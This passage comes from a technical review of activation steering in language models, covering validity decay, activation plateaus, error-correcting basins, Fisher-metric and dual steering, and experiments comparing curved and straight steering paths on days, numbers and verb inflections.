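where ψ is the computation in the later layers. A step towards the centre of Mistral's weekday circle is nearly such a displacement if the model reads only the angle.

Grant and colleagues contrast these harmless displacements with pernicious ones, which activate pathways that natural inputs never use. The output may then look right for the wrong reason, or the change may show up only on some other input. They tested three common interventions, including adding a mean difference, and all three measurably shifted the distribution of activations away from the natural one. This result alone doesn't count against the interventions because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, a divergence signal responds to both harmless and pernicious cases.

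### Validity that decays with distance

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, make the link between distance and damage explicit. They assume that training leaves activations concentrated near a low-dimensional set, and that the later layers decode an activation less reliably the farther it is from that set. Averaged over inputs, this reliability becomes a function D of the steering multiplier α:

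D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−q).

Here α₀ is the multiplier at which the straight path meets the manifold, L sets how quickly validity falls and q sets how heavy the tail is. All three take different values for positive and negative α. The model for the log-odds of the desired answer over its opposite is

(aα + b)·D(α) + c,

and for "utility", the log-odds of giving a valid answer of either kind, it is u·D(α) + w. Steering thus has a direct effect on preference and affects utility only through the loss of validity.

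With α₀ = 0, L = 4 and q = 1, validity is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 at multipliers of 1, 2 and 4. If a = 1 and b = c = 0, the preference log-odds at those multipliers are 0.8, 1 and 0.8, so they peak at a multiplier of 2 and then decline. For large multipliers, the log-odds are roughly proportional to α^(1−2q), so they keep growing if q is below ½, level off if q is ½, and fall if q is above ½. The formula therefore covers both the linear range that Bigelow and colleagues found and the decline beyond it.

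Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three sets of behaviours. For difference-of-means vectors, the curves explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in every case. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the preference curve has nine adjustable constants and the utility curve eight, enough to fit most smooth curves with a single hump. For the test questions, they also refitted the constants instead of predicting the results from the earlier fit. They never measured the distance from an activation to a manifold, so the data show that utility falls with the multiplier but not why.

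In some settings, utility rose slightly under a small push. Xu and colleagues suggest that the unsteered activation may not lie exactly on the manifold. The free constant α₀ allows for this, but it also makes their account hard to refute, since it lets them fit a peak almost anywhere. They measure utility as the probability of two prepared answers, so it also falls when the model shifts probability to a different but equally fluent wording.

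Strong steering can also do damage for a simpler reason. In most models, an MLP rescales an activation to a standard length before using it, so its output depends on the direction of h + αv. As α grows, this direction approaches that of v, and the MLP output becomes nearly the same for every prompt. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* when they tried to study activations along straight lines. Far along these lines, a block of layers only added a constant. Strong steering would lose information from the prompt in this way even if natural activations filled a flat plane.

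### Activation plateaus

A more direct way to test how later layers respond to a displaced activation is to move one gradually and watch the output. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, did this in GPT-2 Large with pairs of texts that differ only in the last token. They moved the last token's activation in an early layer step by step from its value in one text to its value in the other. The output changed at a steady rate for some pairs, but for others it hardly changed near either end and switched abruptly somewhere in the middle. The stretches where the output hardly changes are called activation plateaus.

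Plateaus became flatter, and the boundaries between them sharper, as more layers separated the displacement from the measurement. The plateaus disappeared when Shinkle and Heimersheim fixed the MLP outputs at their average over the path, but fixing the attention outputs made little difference. The MLPs were also most sensitive to their input at the boundaries. The experiments concentrated on pairs that show plateaus, so they don't measure how common such pairs are.

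In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found regions where moving an activation a short way off the natural set has almost no effect on the output. A step of the same length across a boundary between regions can change the output completely, which suggests that damage does not grow smoothly with distance. The regions emerge during training and are more sharply defined in larger models, and similar prompts tend to fall in the same one.

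However, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built plausible-looking artificial activations from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary vectors and found that these lack the plateaus that surround real activations.

### Error correction that depends on direction

One theory explains plateaus by superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. Each active feature then causes small false readings of others. A model that computes with such features has to suppress the false readings while preserving the true ones, so it should be more sensitive to a push along one feature than to a push of similar size spread over several.

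Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction in six models. They rotated an early activation h towards a direction d without changing its length,

h(θ) = cos θ · h + sin θ · ‖h‖ · d⊥/‖d⊥‖,

where d⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to h. The angle at which the activation near the end of the model had changed by more than a set threshold marked the edge of the plateau. They then rotated towards mixtures of two directions. Let x and y be the parts of the push along each direction, each divided by the size that breaks the plateau on its own. The edge of the plateau fitted the curve

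xᵖ + yᵖ = 1.

If p = 2, this is a circle, so a perturbation leaves the plateau at the same distance along either direction or any mixture of the two. If p is larger, mixtures have to go farther.

In Gemma 2 9B, the median p was 2.30 for contrastive directions, which the researchers computed like steering vectors. It was 2.02 both for random directions and for averaged differences between unrelated texts. Rotating the contrastive directions towards random ones steadily lowered p to 2. The result held in the other five models and when the researchers added the vector instead of rotating towards it.

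The effect is small. An equal mixture of two directions breaks the plateau at 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times the size of a push along one direction. This ratio is 1.05 for p = 2.3 and would be 1.41 if each direction had a fully independent threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true p is higher because contrastive directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them.

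These results suggest that models treat some straight directions specially, and that equal displacements in different directions have unequal effects. They do not show what the correction is for. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention another possibility, that natural activations lie on a low-dimensional manifold and later layers return activations to it after small displacements.

### Basins around natural activations

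Finlayson and colleagues looked for this kind of correction in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They followed circles through activation space,

γ(θ) = ‖h‖(ĥ cos θ + u sin θ),

where ĥ is the unit vector along a natural activation h and u is a unit vector perpendicular to it. Every point on the circle has the same length as h, which avoids the problem with straight lines. They passed the whole circle through a block f of one or more layers and measured two things about the resulting curve η(θ) = f(γ(θ)). Norm growth, ‖η(θ)‖/‖γ(θ)‖, is the factor by which the block lengthens a vector. Speed, ‖η′(θ)‖, is how fast the output moves as the angle changes. Where the speed is low, the block squeezes nearby points together, and a region of low speed between two peaks is a basin.

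Natural activations lay in a region of modest norm growth surrounded by regions of high growth, often on a small bump in the middle. To test whether this was special to natural activations, Finlayson and colleagues sampled artificial ones from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. The artificial activations fell in the same broad region but missed the bump, and many layers reduced their norm, which rarely happened to natural ones. When one natural and one Gaussian activation were paired, comparing their norm growth at the best layer identified the natural one 97% of the time in Qwen, 98% in Llama and almost always in OLMo. In some early and late layers, the comparison did little better than chance.

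The growth rates of artificial activations moved towards the natural rates over successive layers. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which the model moves artificial activations towards more natural regions. The evidence is indirect, because an activation can grow at a typical rate without having sensible content.

Circles through two activations gave clearer results. Between two natural activations, the speed rose to a peak, called a velocity barrier, with a basin on each side. Pairs of Gaussian activations generally shared one basin. Barrier height distinguished natural pairs from Gaussian pairs with 94% to 98% accuracy by the same ranking measure. The Gaussian activations matched the mean and covariance of the real ones, so a distance computed from those statistics would not detect the difference.

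These basins are evidence that natural activations form separate regions, not that they lie along a curve. The pairs came from random tokens in unrelated documents. Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complicated structure among very similar activations, which may occupy a low-dimensional manifold.

### Refusal and language basins

If steering moves an activation from one basin to another, there should be basins along steering directions. Finlayson and colleagues mapped Llama 3 8B Instruct's activations along its refusal direction and found that they lay in one basin during an ordinary answer and in another during a refusal. When only the first token of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" had its activation moved into the refusal basin, the model refused, and most later tokens fell in that basin without further steering. Experimenters usually apply a weaker push at every position, so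 a single stronger push may be a less intrusive alternative. However, the published maps cover only a couple of requests.

Steering between languages allowed a larger test, because the script of a single token shows whether steering worked. In Llama 3.1 8B, English, Chinese and Greek activations each had their own basin, and the English one was the largest. Finlayson and colleagues steered with the Chinese centroid minus the English centroid at layer 16. They predicted that steering fails when it undershoots or overshoots the Chinese basin, so the best steering strength should put each activation where the speed is lowest.

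Their adaptive method finds this point separately for each activation. If the only other basin lies in the opposite direction, which often means the output is already Chinese, the method applies no steering. The direction never changes, so this is still linear steering. They compared it with the plain centroid difference, with a single strength tuned on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia, and with an oracle that picks the best strength for each activation by looking at the result. The table shows how often the most probable next token was in the wrong or the right script, for 10,000 tokens from each source. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

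| Strength | Non-Chinese, general web text | Chinese, general web text | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 18.74% | 58.61% | 17.16% |
| Tuned, same for all | 8.18% | 74.81% | 11.18% |
| Adaptive | 6.61% | 77.94% | 10.55% |
| Oracle | 3.92% | 82.36% | 4.43% |

On web text, which differs from the text used for tuning, the adaptive method cut the remaining failures by about a fifth. It closed 37% of the gap between the tuned strength and the oracle there, but only 9% on Wikipedia. Most of the improvement over the untuned vector came from tuning the strength, a single number. So the prediction about basins was correct, but the basins give only a rough estimate of the best strength.

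The oracle's result is more informative about curvature. With the right strength, a straight push in one fixed direction left only 3.92% of web tokens in the wrong script, and most of those came from half-finished words that no strength could turn into Chinese. A curved path could therefore improve on the oracle by at most four percentage points. The test covers only one pair of languages and one next token, and it counts a Chinese character as a success even if it makes no sense. It therefore provides little evidence about fluency, where the off-manifold explanation matters most.

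Varying the strength helped here, although Braun concluded that strength was not the main cause of failures on persona datasets. Changing the strength cannot fix a direction that is wrong for the input, but in this task one direction separates English from Chinese for almost every token.

### Distance and repair

The validity-decay and basin accounts make similar predictions for very strong steering but different ones for moderate steering. An activation steered from English to Chinese leaves a stable region, crosses a sensitive one and enters another stable region, so reliability need not keep falling as steering gets stronger. The accounts conflict less if distance is measured to the nearest natural activation of any kind, because steering towards Chinese first increases this distance and then reduces it. Xu and colleagues instead assume that validity falls with the size of the multiplier.

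Even with the better definition, distance only partly predicts failure. Later layers respond more to some directions than to others at the same angle, and not at all to displacements in the null space. They also correct many displacements.

Repair can make steering fail. If a push stops short of a boundary, later layers may return the activation to the region it came from, and the steering has no effect. If the push goes just past the boundary, the same process helps by pulling the activation towards the target. It could also carry the activation into a third region and cause an off-target effect. The tests on unrelated tokens cannot show where later layers would send a point halfway along the chord from Monday to Thursday.

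None of these studies varied the distance within one basin and scored whole answers, so the off-manifold explanation of lost fluency remains untested.

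## Geometries defined by a model's outputs

Distance from the natural activations poorly predicts the effect of a steering step, so an alternative is to measure the step by how much it changes the model's output. Wurgaft and colleagues present this as one of three ways to choose a metric. In their view, steering always follows a shortest path, and methods differ in the metric they use to measure its length.

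### Three metrics

The flat metric, G_I = I, is the one behind linear steering.

The density metric depends on how common natural activations are near h:

G_E(h) = I / (a·e^(−E(h)) + b).

Here E(h) is an energy proportional to −log p(h), p is the density of natural activations, and a and b are positive constants. Steps are short where activations are dense and long where they are sparse, and the constants determine whether the shortest path bends enough to stay among natural activations. Suppose e^(−E) is 1 on the circle of weekdays and 0 everywhere else. A step off the circle is then √((a + b)/b) times as long as the same step on it. The arc from Monday to Thursday is shorter than the chord only if this factor exceeds 1.38, as before, so a must be more than about 0.9 times b.

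In their language-model experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues assume, without estimating the density, that their curve through the centroids follows the dense region. If the activations instead form seven separate clumps, one per day of the week, the gaps between neighbouring days are also sparse, and the density metric gives no reason to cross a gap along an arc.

The pullback metric measures a step by its effect on the output:

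G_F(h) = J(h)ᵀ g(F(h)) J(h) + εI.

F is the function that turns an activation into output probabilities, g is a metric on those outputs, and ε is a small positive number. J is the Jacobian of F, the matrix of its first derivatives. A small step d changes the output by about Jd. Apart from the last term, the squared length of d is therefore (Jd)ᵀg(Jd), the squared length of the change in output.

For weekdays, the outputs are eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. They sum to one, so J has rank at most 7. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, at least 4,089 independent directions therefore have no first-order effect on the output. The term εI gives steps in those directions a small length. Without it, a path could move in those directions without getting longer.

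### Hellinger distance

To compare outputs, Wurgaft and colleagues use the Hellinger distance,

d_H(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖,

where √p is the list of square roots of the probabilities in p. The squares of these entries sum to one, so each distribution becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Changes to small probabilities count for more. With two outcomes, raising one from 0% to 10% moves the distribution about three times as far as raising it from 50% to 60%.

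Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q). For small changes it is about four times the squared Hellinger distance, so both define the Fisher metric up to a constant factor.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, gives a reason to prefer the pullback of the Fisher metric. Multiplying every activation in a layer by an invertible matrix, then undoing the change in the next layer, can change the ordinary distances between activations but not the model's outputs. By Chentsov's theorem, the Fisher metric is the only metric on probability distributions, up to scale, that stays the same under transformations that preserve statistical information. Picozzi also checked that the pullback correctly predicts the effect of a small push. Over 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, from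 11 models, the median ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence was 1.000, with a range of 0.948 to 1.224.

However, the term εI reintroduces ordinary distance. When Picozzi changed the coordinates and transformed this term along with everything else, the recommended steering direction stayed the same to within 10⁻¹². Resetting the term to the identity in the new coordinates changed the direction substantially. Methods that add a multiple of the identity therefore still depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

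### The shortest change of output can skip days

Under a pullback metric, a path is longer the more the output changes along it, but passing through unnatural outputs adds no extra length. Suppose that for each day the model puts all its probability on that day. Any two days are then a quarter of a circle apart on the sphere. The shortest path from Monday to Thursday blends those two days directly, and the path through Tuesday and Wednesday is three times as long.

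The Hellinger distance alone would not put the days in order, so Wurgaft and colleagues fit a second curve, which they call the behaviour manifold, through the average output distributions and measure length along it. When they stopped requiring outputs to follow this curve in a small video model, the activations that reproduced the shortest change of output left the activation manifold.

Computing J at every point of a path takes a lot of computation. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this by searching numerically for activations whose outputs match a series of points on the behaviour manifold. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) train an encoder, a network that maps activations into a space where ordinary distance approximates the Hellinger distance between outputs. They then pull the flat metric of that space back to the activations. This method doesn't need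 labelled centroids or a known order, but it gave less natural paths than existing methods on the two tasks with the most possible answers.

### Why adding a probe mixes two kinds of object

At the final layer, F is simple enough to analyse exactly, because only the softmax separates the activation from the output. The softmax exponentiates the tokens' scores and rescales them to sum to one. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) study this case in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. They write λ for the final activation, so the score of token y is λ·γ(y), where γ(y) is the token's output vector as before.

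Take a concept with two values, such as male and female. A linear probe for it is a vector β such that β·λ + b is the log-odds of the female value. A common way to steer with a probe is to add it to the activation,

λ ← λ + tβ,

which Park and colleagues call Euclidean steering. They object that this is a type mismatch. The vector β is a rule for reading a number from an activation, and λ is an activation. As Yao and colleagues pointed out, the two transform differently when the coordinates change, so their sum depends on the coordinates chosen.

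Park and colleagues instead add the probe to the dual coordinates of the activation,

φ(λ) = E[γ | λ] = Σ p(y | λ) γ(y),

the average of the output vectors weighted by the current probabilities. An output vector, like a probe, is something one multiplies with an activation to get a score. So φ(λ) and β are the same kind of object, and adding them makes sense in any coordinates. Dual steering moves the activation so that

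φ(λ_t) = φ(λ_0) + tβ.

This path is straight in the dual coordinates and usually curved in activation space.

The objection applies to probes but not to steering vectors computed in the standard way, as the difference between two mean activations. That difference is already a displacement in activation space, so adding it to an activation involves no mismatch.

Following a straight line also gives different results in the two sets of coordinates. Park and colleagues interpolated between the captions "a black dog" and "a white dog" in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images. Halfway along the straight line between the activations, the model favoured images of black-and-white dogs, which fit both captions. Halfway along the straight line between the dual coordinates, it spread its probability over images of black dogs and images of white dogs. They call both lines geodesics, but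 neither is a shortest path under a metric.

### The optimality theorem

Consider the prompt "He is my", and suppose the next word may be "father", "mother" or "friend". Ideally, steering from male to female would move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" alone. To make this precise, Park and colleagues sort the vocabulary into pairs that differ only in the concept, such as father and mother, and neutral tokens. A distribution is concept-factorizable if it has the form

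p(member w of pair i) = P(w)·Q(i), and p(y) = Q(y) for each neutral token y.

P is the split between male and female, which is the same for every pair. Q describes how the model divides its probability among the pairs and the neutral tokens, and steering should preserve Q.

The theorem assumes that the probe gives the exact log-odds of the concept at every activation. Suppose λ̂ minimizes KL(p₀‖p) among all activations with β·λ = c, where c is the target value, p₀ is the starting distribution and p is the steered one. Then φ(λ̂) = φ(λ₀) + tβ for some number t, so λ̂ lies on the dual steering path. If the distribution is also factorizable at the start and at every activation with β·λ = c, then λ̂ changes Q as little as possible, as measured by KL(Q₀‖Q).

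The proof is short. The gradient of KL(p₀‖p) with respect to λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). At the minimum, a small move perpendicular to β must leave the divergence unchanged to first order, so this gradient can only point along β. For the second part, factorization splits the divergence into

KL(p₀‖p) = m·KL(P₀‖P) + KL(Q₀‖Q),

where m is the total starting probability of the pairs. Fixing the probe's value fixes P and hence the first term, so the activation that minimises the sum also minimises the second term.

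Factorization is a strong assumption because it requires that if "mother" is nine times as probable as "father", then "aunt" is also nine times as probable as "uncle" in the same context. The theorem also doesn't account for where natural activations lie, so its optimal activation could be far from any that the model produces in ordinary use.

### Father, mother and friend

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let the output vectors be (−1, 0) for "father", (1, 0) for "mother" and (0.9, 1) for "friend", with starting probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. These probabilities put the activation at λ₀ = (−1.04, −0.10). The probe (2, 0) returns twice the first coordinate, which equals the log-odds of "mother" over "father". The aim is to raise the share of "mother" in the pair's total probability to 0.9, which requires log-odds of log 9 ≈ 2.20 and so a first coordinate of 1.10.

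Adding the probe changes only the first coordinate, so the activation ends at (1.10, −0.10). The three words then have scores of −1.10, 1.10 and 0.88, and the exponentials of these scores are 0.33, 3.00 and 2.42. Dividing 2.42 by the sum of the exponentials gives "friend" a probability of 0.42. This probability rises because the word's output vector has a component of 0.9 in the probe's direction.

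For the dual path, the starting point is

φ(λ₀) = 0.8·(−1, 0) + 0.1·(1, 0) + 0.1·(0.9, 1) = (−0.61, 0.10).

Only "friend" has a non-zero second entry, so the second dual coordinate is the probability of "friend". Adding a multiple of (2, 0) leaves that probability at 0.10. The other 0.90 splits nine to one between "mother" (0.81) and "father" (0.09). The dual coordinates are then (0.81, 0.10), so t = 0.71.

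| | Father | Mother | Friend | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Adding the probe | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 1.79 |
| Dual path | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 1.54 |
| First dual direction, kept fixed | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

In activation space, the dual path ends at (1.10, −1.98), a distance of 2.85 from the start, compared with 2.14 for plain addition. Dual steering therefore moves the activation farther while changing the output less.

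A single straight push of (2.14, −1.88) would reach the same end point. The output depends only on where the activation ends up, so plain addition failed only because its direction was wrong. The curve matters for finding the right direction because the dual path turns. At the start, the second coordinate falls by 1.68 for each unit the first rises, and by the end it falls by only 0.10. Keeping to the initial direction overshoots and pushes "friend" down to 0.02 (last row of the table).

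### Computing the path

To follow the dual path in practice, one takes small steps Δλ that solve

C(λ) Δλ = sβ,

where s is a small number and C(λ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors under the current probabilities. This matrix is the Fisher metric at the final layer, since a small step changes the output by a KL divergence of about ½ΔλᵀC(λ)Δλ. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, point out that ΔλᵀC(λ)Δλ is the variance of the changes in the tokens' scores, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Raising every score by the same amount therefore costs nothing.

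The equation does not always have a solution, because an average of output vectors can't leave the region those vectors enclose. In the example, the dual path can't go past (0.99, 0.10), where the probability of "father" reaches zero. A confident model starts near such a boundary. If it gives almost all its probability to "father" and "uncle", then C(λ) contains almost no variation between "father" and "mother", and no reasonable step moves φ in that direction.

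Park and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the identity, as in a regularised Newton method. They solve

(C(λ) + εI)v = β

with ε = 0.005, take a step of fixed length along v, and recompute C. If C has no variation at all along β, the solution is v = β/ε, which is ordinary addition. A confident model thus gets something close to a Euclidean step until the alternatives have enough probability to show up in C. The change in φ accordingly lined up poorly with β at first, then better, and then worse again as the path approached another boundary. What Park and colleagues tested is therefore an approximation to the path in the theorem.

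### Results on Gemma and MetaCLIP

The language experiments used Gemma 3 4B and more than 300 token pairs. The concepts included changing a verb to its third-person, "-ing" or past form, and changing English to French. Park and colleagues took contexts from web text and kept those where the three most probable next tokens all belonged to these pairs and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. For MetaCLIP-2, the outputs were photographs or synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, and the concepts included changing dog to cat and blue to red.

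They steered until the target's share of the pairs reached 0.9999, tracking the total probability of the pairs, the divergence KL(Q₀‖Q), and how far the ranking of the off-target items shifted. Dual steering did better on all three measures in their main comparison, which covered English to French, yellow to green, and carrot to broccoli.

After the text "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", while Euclidean steering moved much of it to unrelated words such as "to". When the caption "a photo of one cat" was steered from cat to dog, Euclidean steering made a picture of a cat with a dog the top result for part of the steering path. That picture's probability should not have changed, because it already contains both animals.

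The assumption of an exact probe did not hold. At the same probe value, activations on the dual path usually gave the target concept a lower probability than natural activations. The comparison between methods is still fair because Park and colleagues made it at equal concept probabilities. But the measures of success are close to the quantity that dual steering is designed to minimise, and they cover only one prediction.

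Ordinary addition does about as well when it keeps the total probability of the pairs roughly constant. This can happen when the pairs start with nearly all the probability and the steering direction favours them over neutral tokens. In the experiments, this condition often held when β was the difference between mean activations. Addition then preserved Q well by the KL measure on several concepts, though it still shifted the rankings more. This fits the type argument, since a difference of activations is a displacement. The main comparison instead used the difference between mean dual coordinates, which puts addition at a disadvantage.

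Park and colleagues' analysis covers only the final softmax layer. An edit there changes only the next-token probabilities at one position, and one could get the ideal result by reassigning the probability of "father" to "mother" by hand. The experiments are therefore more useful for testing the geometry than for controlling the model.

Entesari and colleagues extend the approach from one token to whole responses, still at the final layer. They train a separate vector u for each position in the response to maximize a reward minus a penalty proportional to uᵀCu, where C is averaged over the unsteered model's responses. On preference and coding tasks, with four models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, the method achieved the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task. Diversity and coherence were comparable to those from sampling many responses and keeping the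 best. The penalty approximates the full divergence only for small vectors, so it provides no guarantee for strong steering.

### FishBack: the same metric at earlier layers

Most steering happens in the middle of the network. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend the method to those layers by pulling the Fisher metric back through the later ones. If J is now the Jacobian of the map from a middle-layer activation h to the final activation λ, then

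G = JᵀCJ and q = Jᵀβ

are the metric and the probe as they appear at the earlier layer. To first order, a push d changes the probe's reading by q·d, and it changes the output by a KL divergence of ½dᵀGd. The cheapest push that changes the reading by r is

d = r·G⁺q / (qᵀG⁺q),

where G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, which inverts it only in the directions where it is not zero. At the last layer J is the identity, and this reduces to a small step of dual steering. If G is the identity, d points along q.

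Wang and colleagues tested three verb inflections on GPT-2 Small, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. They steered each context until the inflected forms had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pairs' probability, then measured the KL divergence over all other tokens. The table gives the median ratio of each method's divergence to FishBack's, so a value above 1 favours FishBack. For the two larger models, the table covers only early and middle layers.

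| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Same procedure with a flat metric | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of five existing methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

At about three-quarters of the depth of the larger models, the advantage over the flat metric was no longer significant.

The flat-metric row is the best evidence that the metric itself helps, but Wang and colleagues did not apply the exact push given by the formula. That push can have such a small component along q that it needs impractically large steps. They therefore fixed the cosine between the applied push and q at 0.3 for GPT-2 Small and 0.5 for the larger models, and used the formula only to choose the rest of the direction. On the larger models, the applied push was always 60° from q, while the formula's push was typically 30° to 47° away.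 The results support using the metric to correct a push, but they do not test whether the formula gives the best one.

The comparison also leaves out cases where either method missed the target. On Qwen3 8B, the flat version reached 23% to 36% of targets, depending on the layer, and FishBack reached 68% to 75%. The flat version's low rate is odd, because q is the direction in which the probe's reading rises fastest per unit of length. The first-order approximation may be inaccurate at these step sizes.

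Using C at an earlier layer without the Jacobian caused more off-target change than FishBack at every layer of GPT-2 Small and Qwen3 8B. On GPT-2 Small, it was also worse than the flat metric at three of four layers. Dual steering as Park and colleagues define it therefore cannot be used unchanged in the middle of a network.

### A stretched space need not be curved

Wang and colleagues call activation space strongly non-Euclidean because a few directions dominate G. In GPT-2 Small, the effective number of directions ranged from about 18 to 131 out of 768, depending on the layer. These figures measure how unevenly G stretches the space, which is different from curvature. If G were the same at every point, a linear change of coordinates would turn it into the identity, and the shortest paths would be straight lines, however uneven the stretching.

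The experiments provide little evidence about how much the geometry of the middle layers varies. On the two larger models, Wang and colleagues computed J once, at the starting activation, and kept it for all 30 steps while updating C and q. Recomputing J at every step took about 30 times as long and gave less accurate results, which they attributed to noise in the estimates. A fixed J should have done badly if the geometry changed quickly along the path, but the noise could have hidden a real benefit from recomputing J.

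Some of the gain doesn't require following a path. Picozzi produced reusable updates by averaging the metric over reference prompts. These updates worked on new prompts and disturbed behaviour on the reference prompts less than Euclidean updates did. Azizi and colleagues' sharp removal is a cruder correction of the same kind. The first term of their steering Hessian is G averaged over prompts and multiplied by the squared steering strength. They delete the directions where the Hessian is largest, while FishBack shrinks the push in the directions where G is large.

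## Experiments on tasks where the correct path is known

Some concepts, such as days of the week and numbers, have an agreed order, so an experimenter who steers a model from Monday to Thursday can check whether its outputs pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. Three studies have compared straight and curved paths on tasks like this. The curved paths mostly gave better intermediate outputs, but the methods compared often differed in more than the shape of the path.

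### The mean of a normal distribution

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, prompted Llama 3.2 1B with lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999 drawn from a normal distribution. The model has a separate token for each number, so its next-token probabilities form a distribution over them. After about 100 numbers, the model's distribution closely matches the one the numbers came from. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of the model's distribution show what it has inferred.

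Prompts with σ = 100 and means of 300, 350 and so on up to 700 gave activations that lie along a curve. To move the mean from 300 to 500 in a straight line, the researchers added half the difference between the outermost centroids at the last layer:

h ← h + ½(c₇₀₀ − c₃₀₀).

The output then had a mean of about 500 but a much larger σ, an off-target effect. Moving the activation along a spline (a smooth curve) through the intermediate centroids changed the mean but kept σ close to 100.

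The widening is odd, because at the last layer a straight path should be ideal for this task. Leaving aside the final rescaling, the logits are linear in the activation. The point halfway between two activations therefore gives each number x a probability proportional to √(p₃₀₀(x)·p₇₀₀(x)). If both distributions are exactly normal with the same σ, the average of their logarithms is, up to a constant,

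−[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] / 4σ² = −(x − 500)² / 2σ² − 200² / 2σ².

This is a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same σ. The final rescaling doesn't explain the widening either. The midpoint between two equally long vectors is shorter than they are, so rescaling lengthens it and makes the output sharper.

Small departures from normality in the tails could be enough. Suppose 1% of each distribution is a background spread evenly over all 1,000 numbers. This raises the σ of each only from 100 to about 105, but raises the σ of the halfway distribution to about 190. With the background, numbers near 300 are no longer extremely improbable under the distribution centred on 700, and vice versa, so the product of the two distributions stays fairly large near both 300 and 700.

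The spline avoids the problem because it passes through the centroid for a mean of 500, where the output has the right width. The straight method went wrong because it moved halfway toward the centroid for 700. Adding c₅₀₀ − c₃₀₀ instead would fix this without following a curve, since it would reach practically the same point as the spline.

A wide output can be natural. In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues used a prompt in which the first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and the rest had a mean of 700. After the switch, the mean of the model's output adjusted quickly, but σ rose and took about 300 tokens to settle. So the model's own route from 300 to 700 also passes through wide distributions when the evidence changes.

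The curve for the mean also had limited use beyond σ = 100. Sarfati and colleagues fitted a second curve for prompts with a mean of 500 and varying σ, then added displacements along the two curves to predict the centroids for other combinations of mean and σ. The predictions did not match the actual centroids. Steering along a fixed linear probe direction widened the output distribution, and a direction that changed gradually with the target mean kept σ steady only for means between 300 and 500.

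### Curves through days, months, letters and ages

Wurgaft and colleagues ran a larger comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of question. Two ask which day or month comes a given number of steps after another. A third asks which letter comes one or two places after a given letter, and a fourth gives Alice's age and asks for the age of Bob, who is up to ten years older. They took the activation at the last token of each question in layer 28 of 32, so that the model would already have computed the answer.

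They first reduced each activation to 64 coordinates with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They then averaged the activations that share a correct answer to get one centroid per answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards Wednesday. They joined the centroids with a cubic spline, a chain of cubic curves that meet with matching slope and curvature. The spline passes through every centroid, and for days and months it closes into a loop.

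Each point on the spline has a coordinate u. For letters and ages, u is the position in the known order. For days and months, u is the centroid's angle in the plane of the two largest components, so the order comes from the activations. Gupta and colleagues checked the order on their own weekday curves by finding the shortest closed route through the seven centroids, which visits them in calendar order.

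If s(u) is the point on the spline at coordinate u, the two paths from centroid c₀ to centroid c₁ are

straight: (1 − t)c₀ + tc₁,

curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁),

as t goes from 0 to 1. At 50 points along each path, Wurgaft and colleagues put the point in place of the activation and recorded the output probabilities, averaged over 16 prompts. They did this for up to 50 pairs of start and end.

They also found that distance along the activation manifold correlated with distance along the behaviour manifold at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters and ages. The correlations for straight-line distance between activations were only 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. Much of this pattern follows from joining the points in the same order in both spaces, so it is weaker evidence of a shared geometry than it appears. If you label 24 random points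 with letters in each of two high-dimensional spaces and connect them in alphabetical order, distance along either curve grows with the number of letters between two points. Distances along the two curves therefore correlate strongly, even though the straight-line distances are all about the same.

### The energy score

To judge a path's outputs, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far they were from the behaviour manifold, the curve through the average output distributions. The energy of a path is

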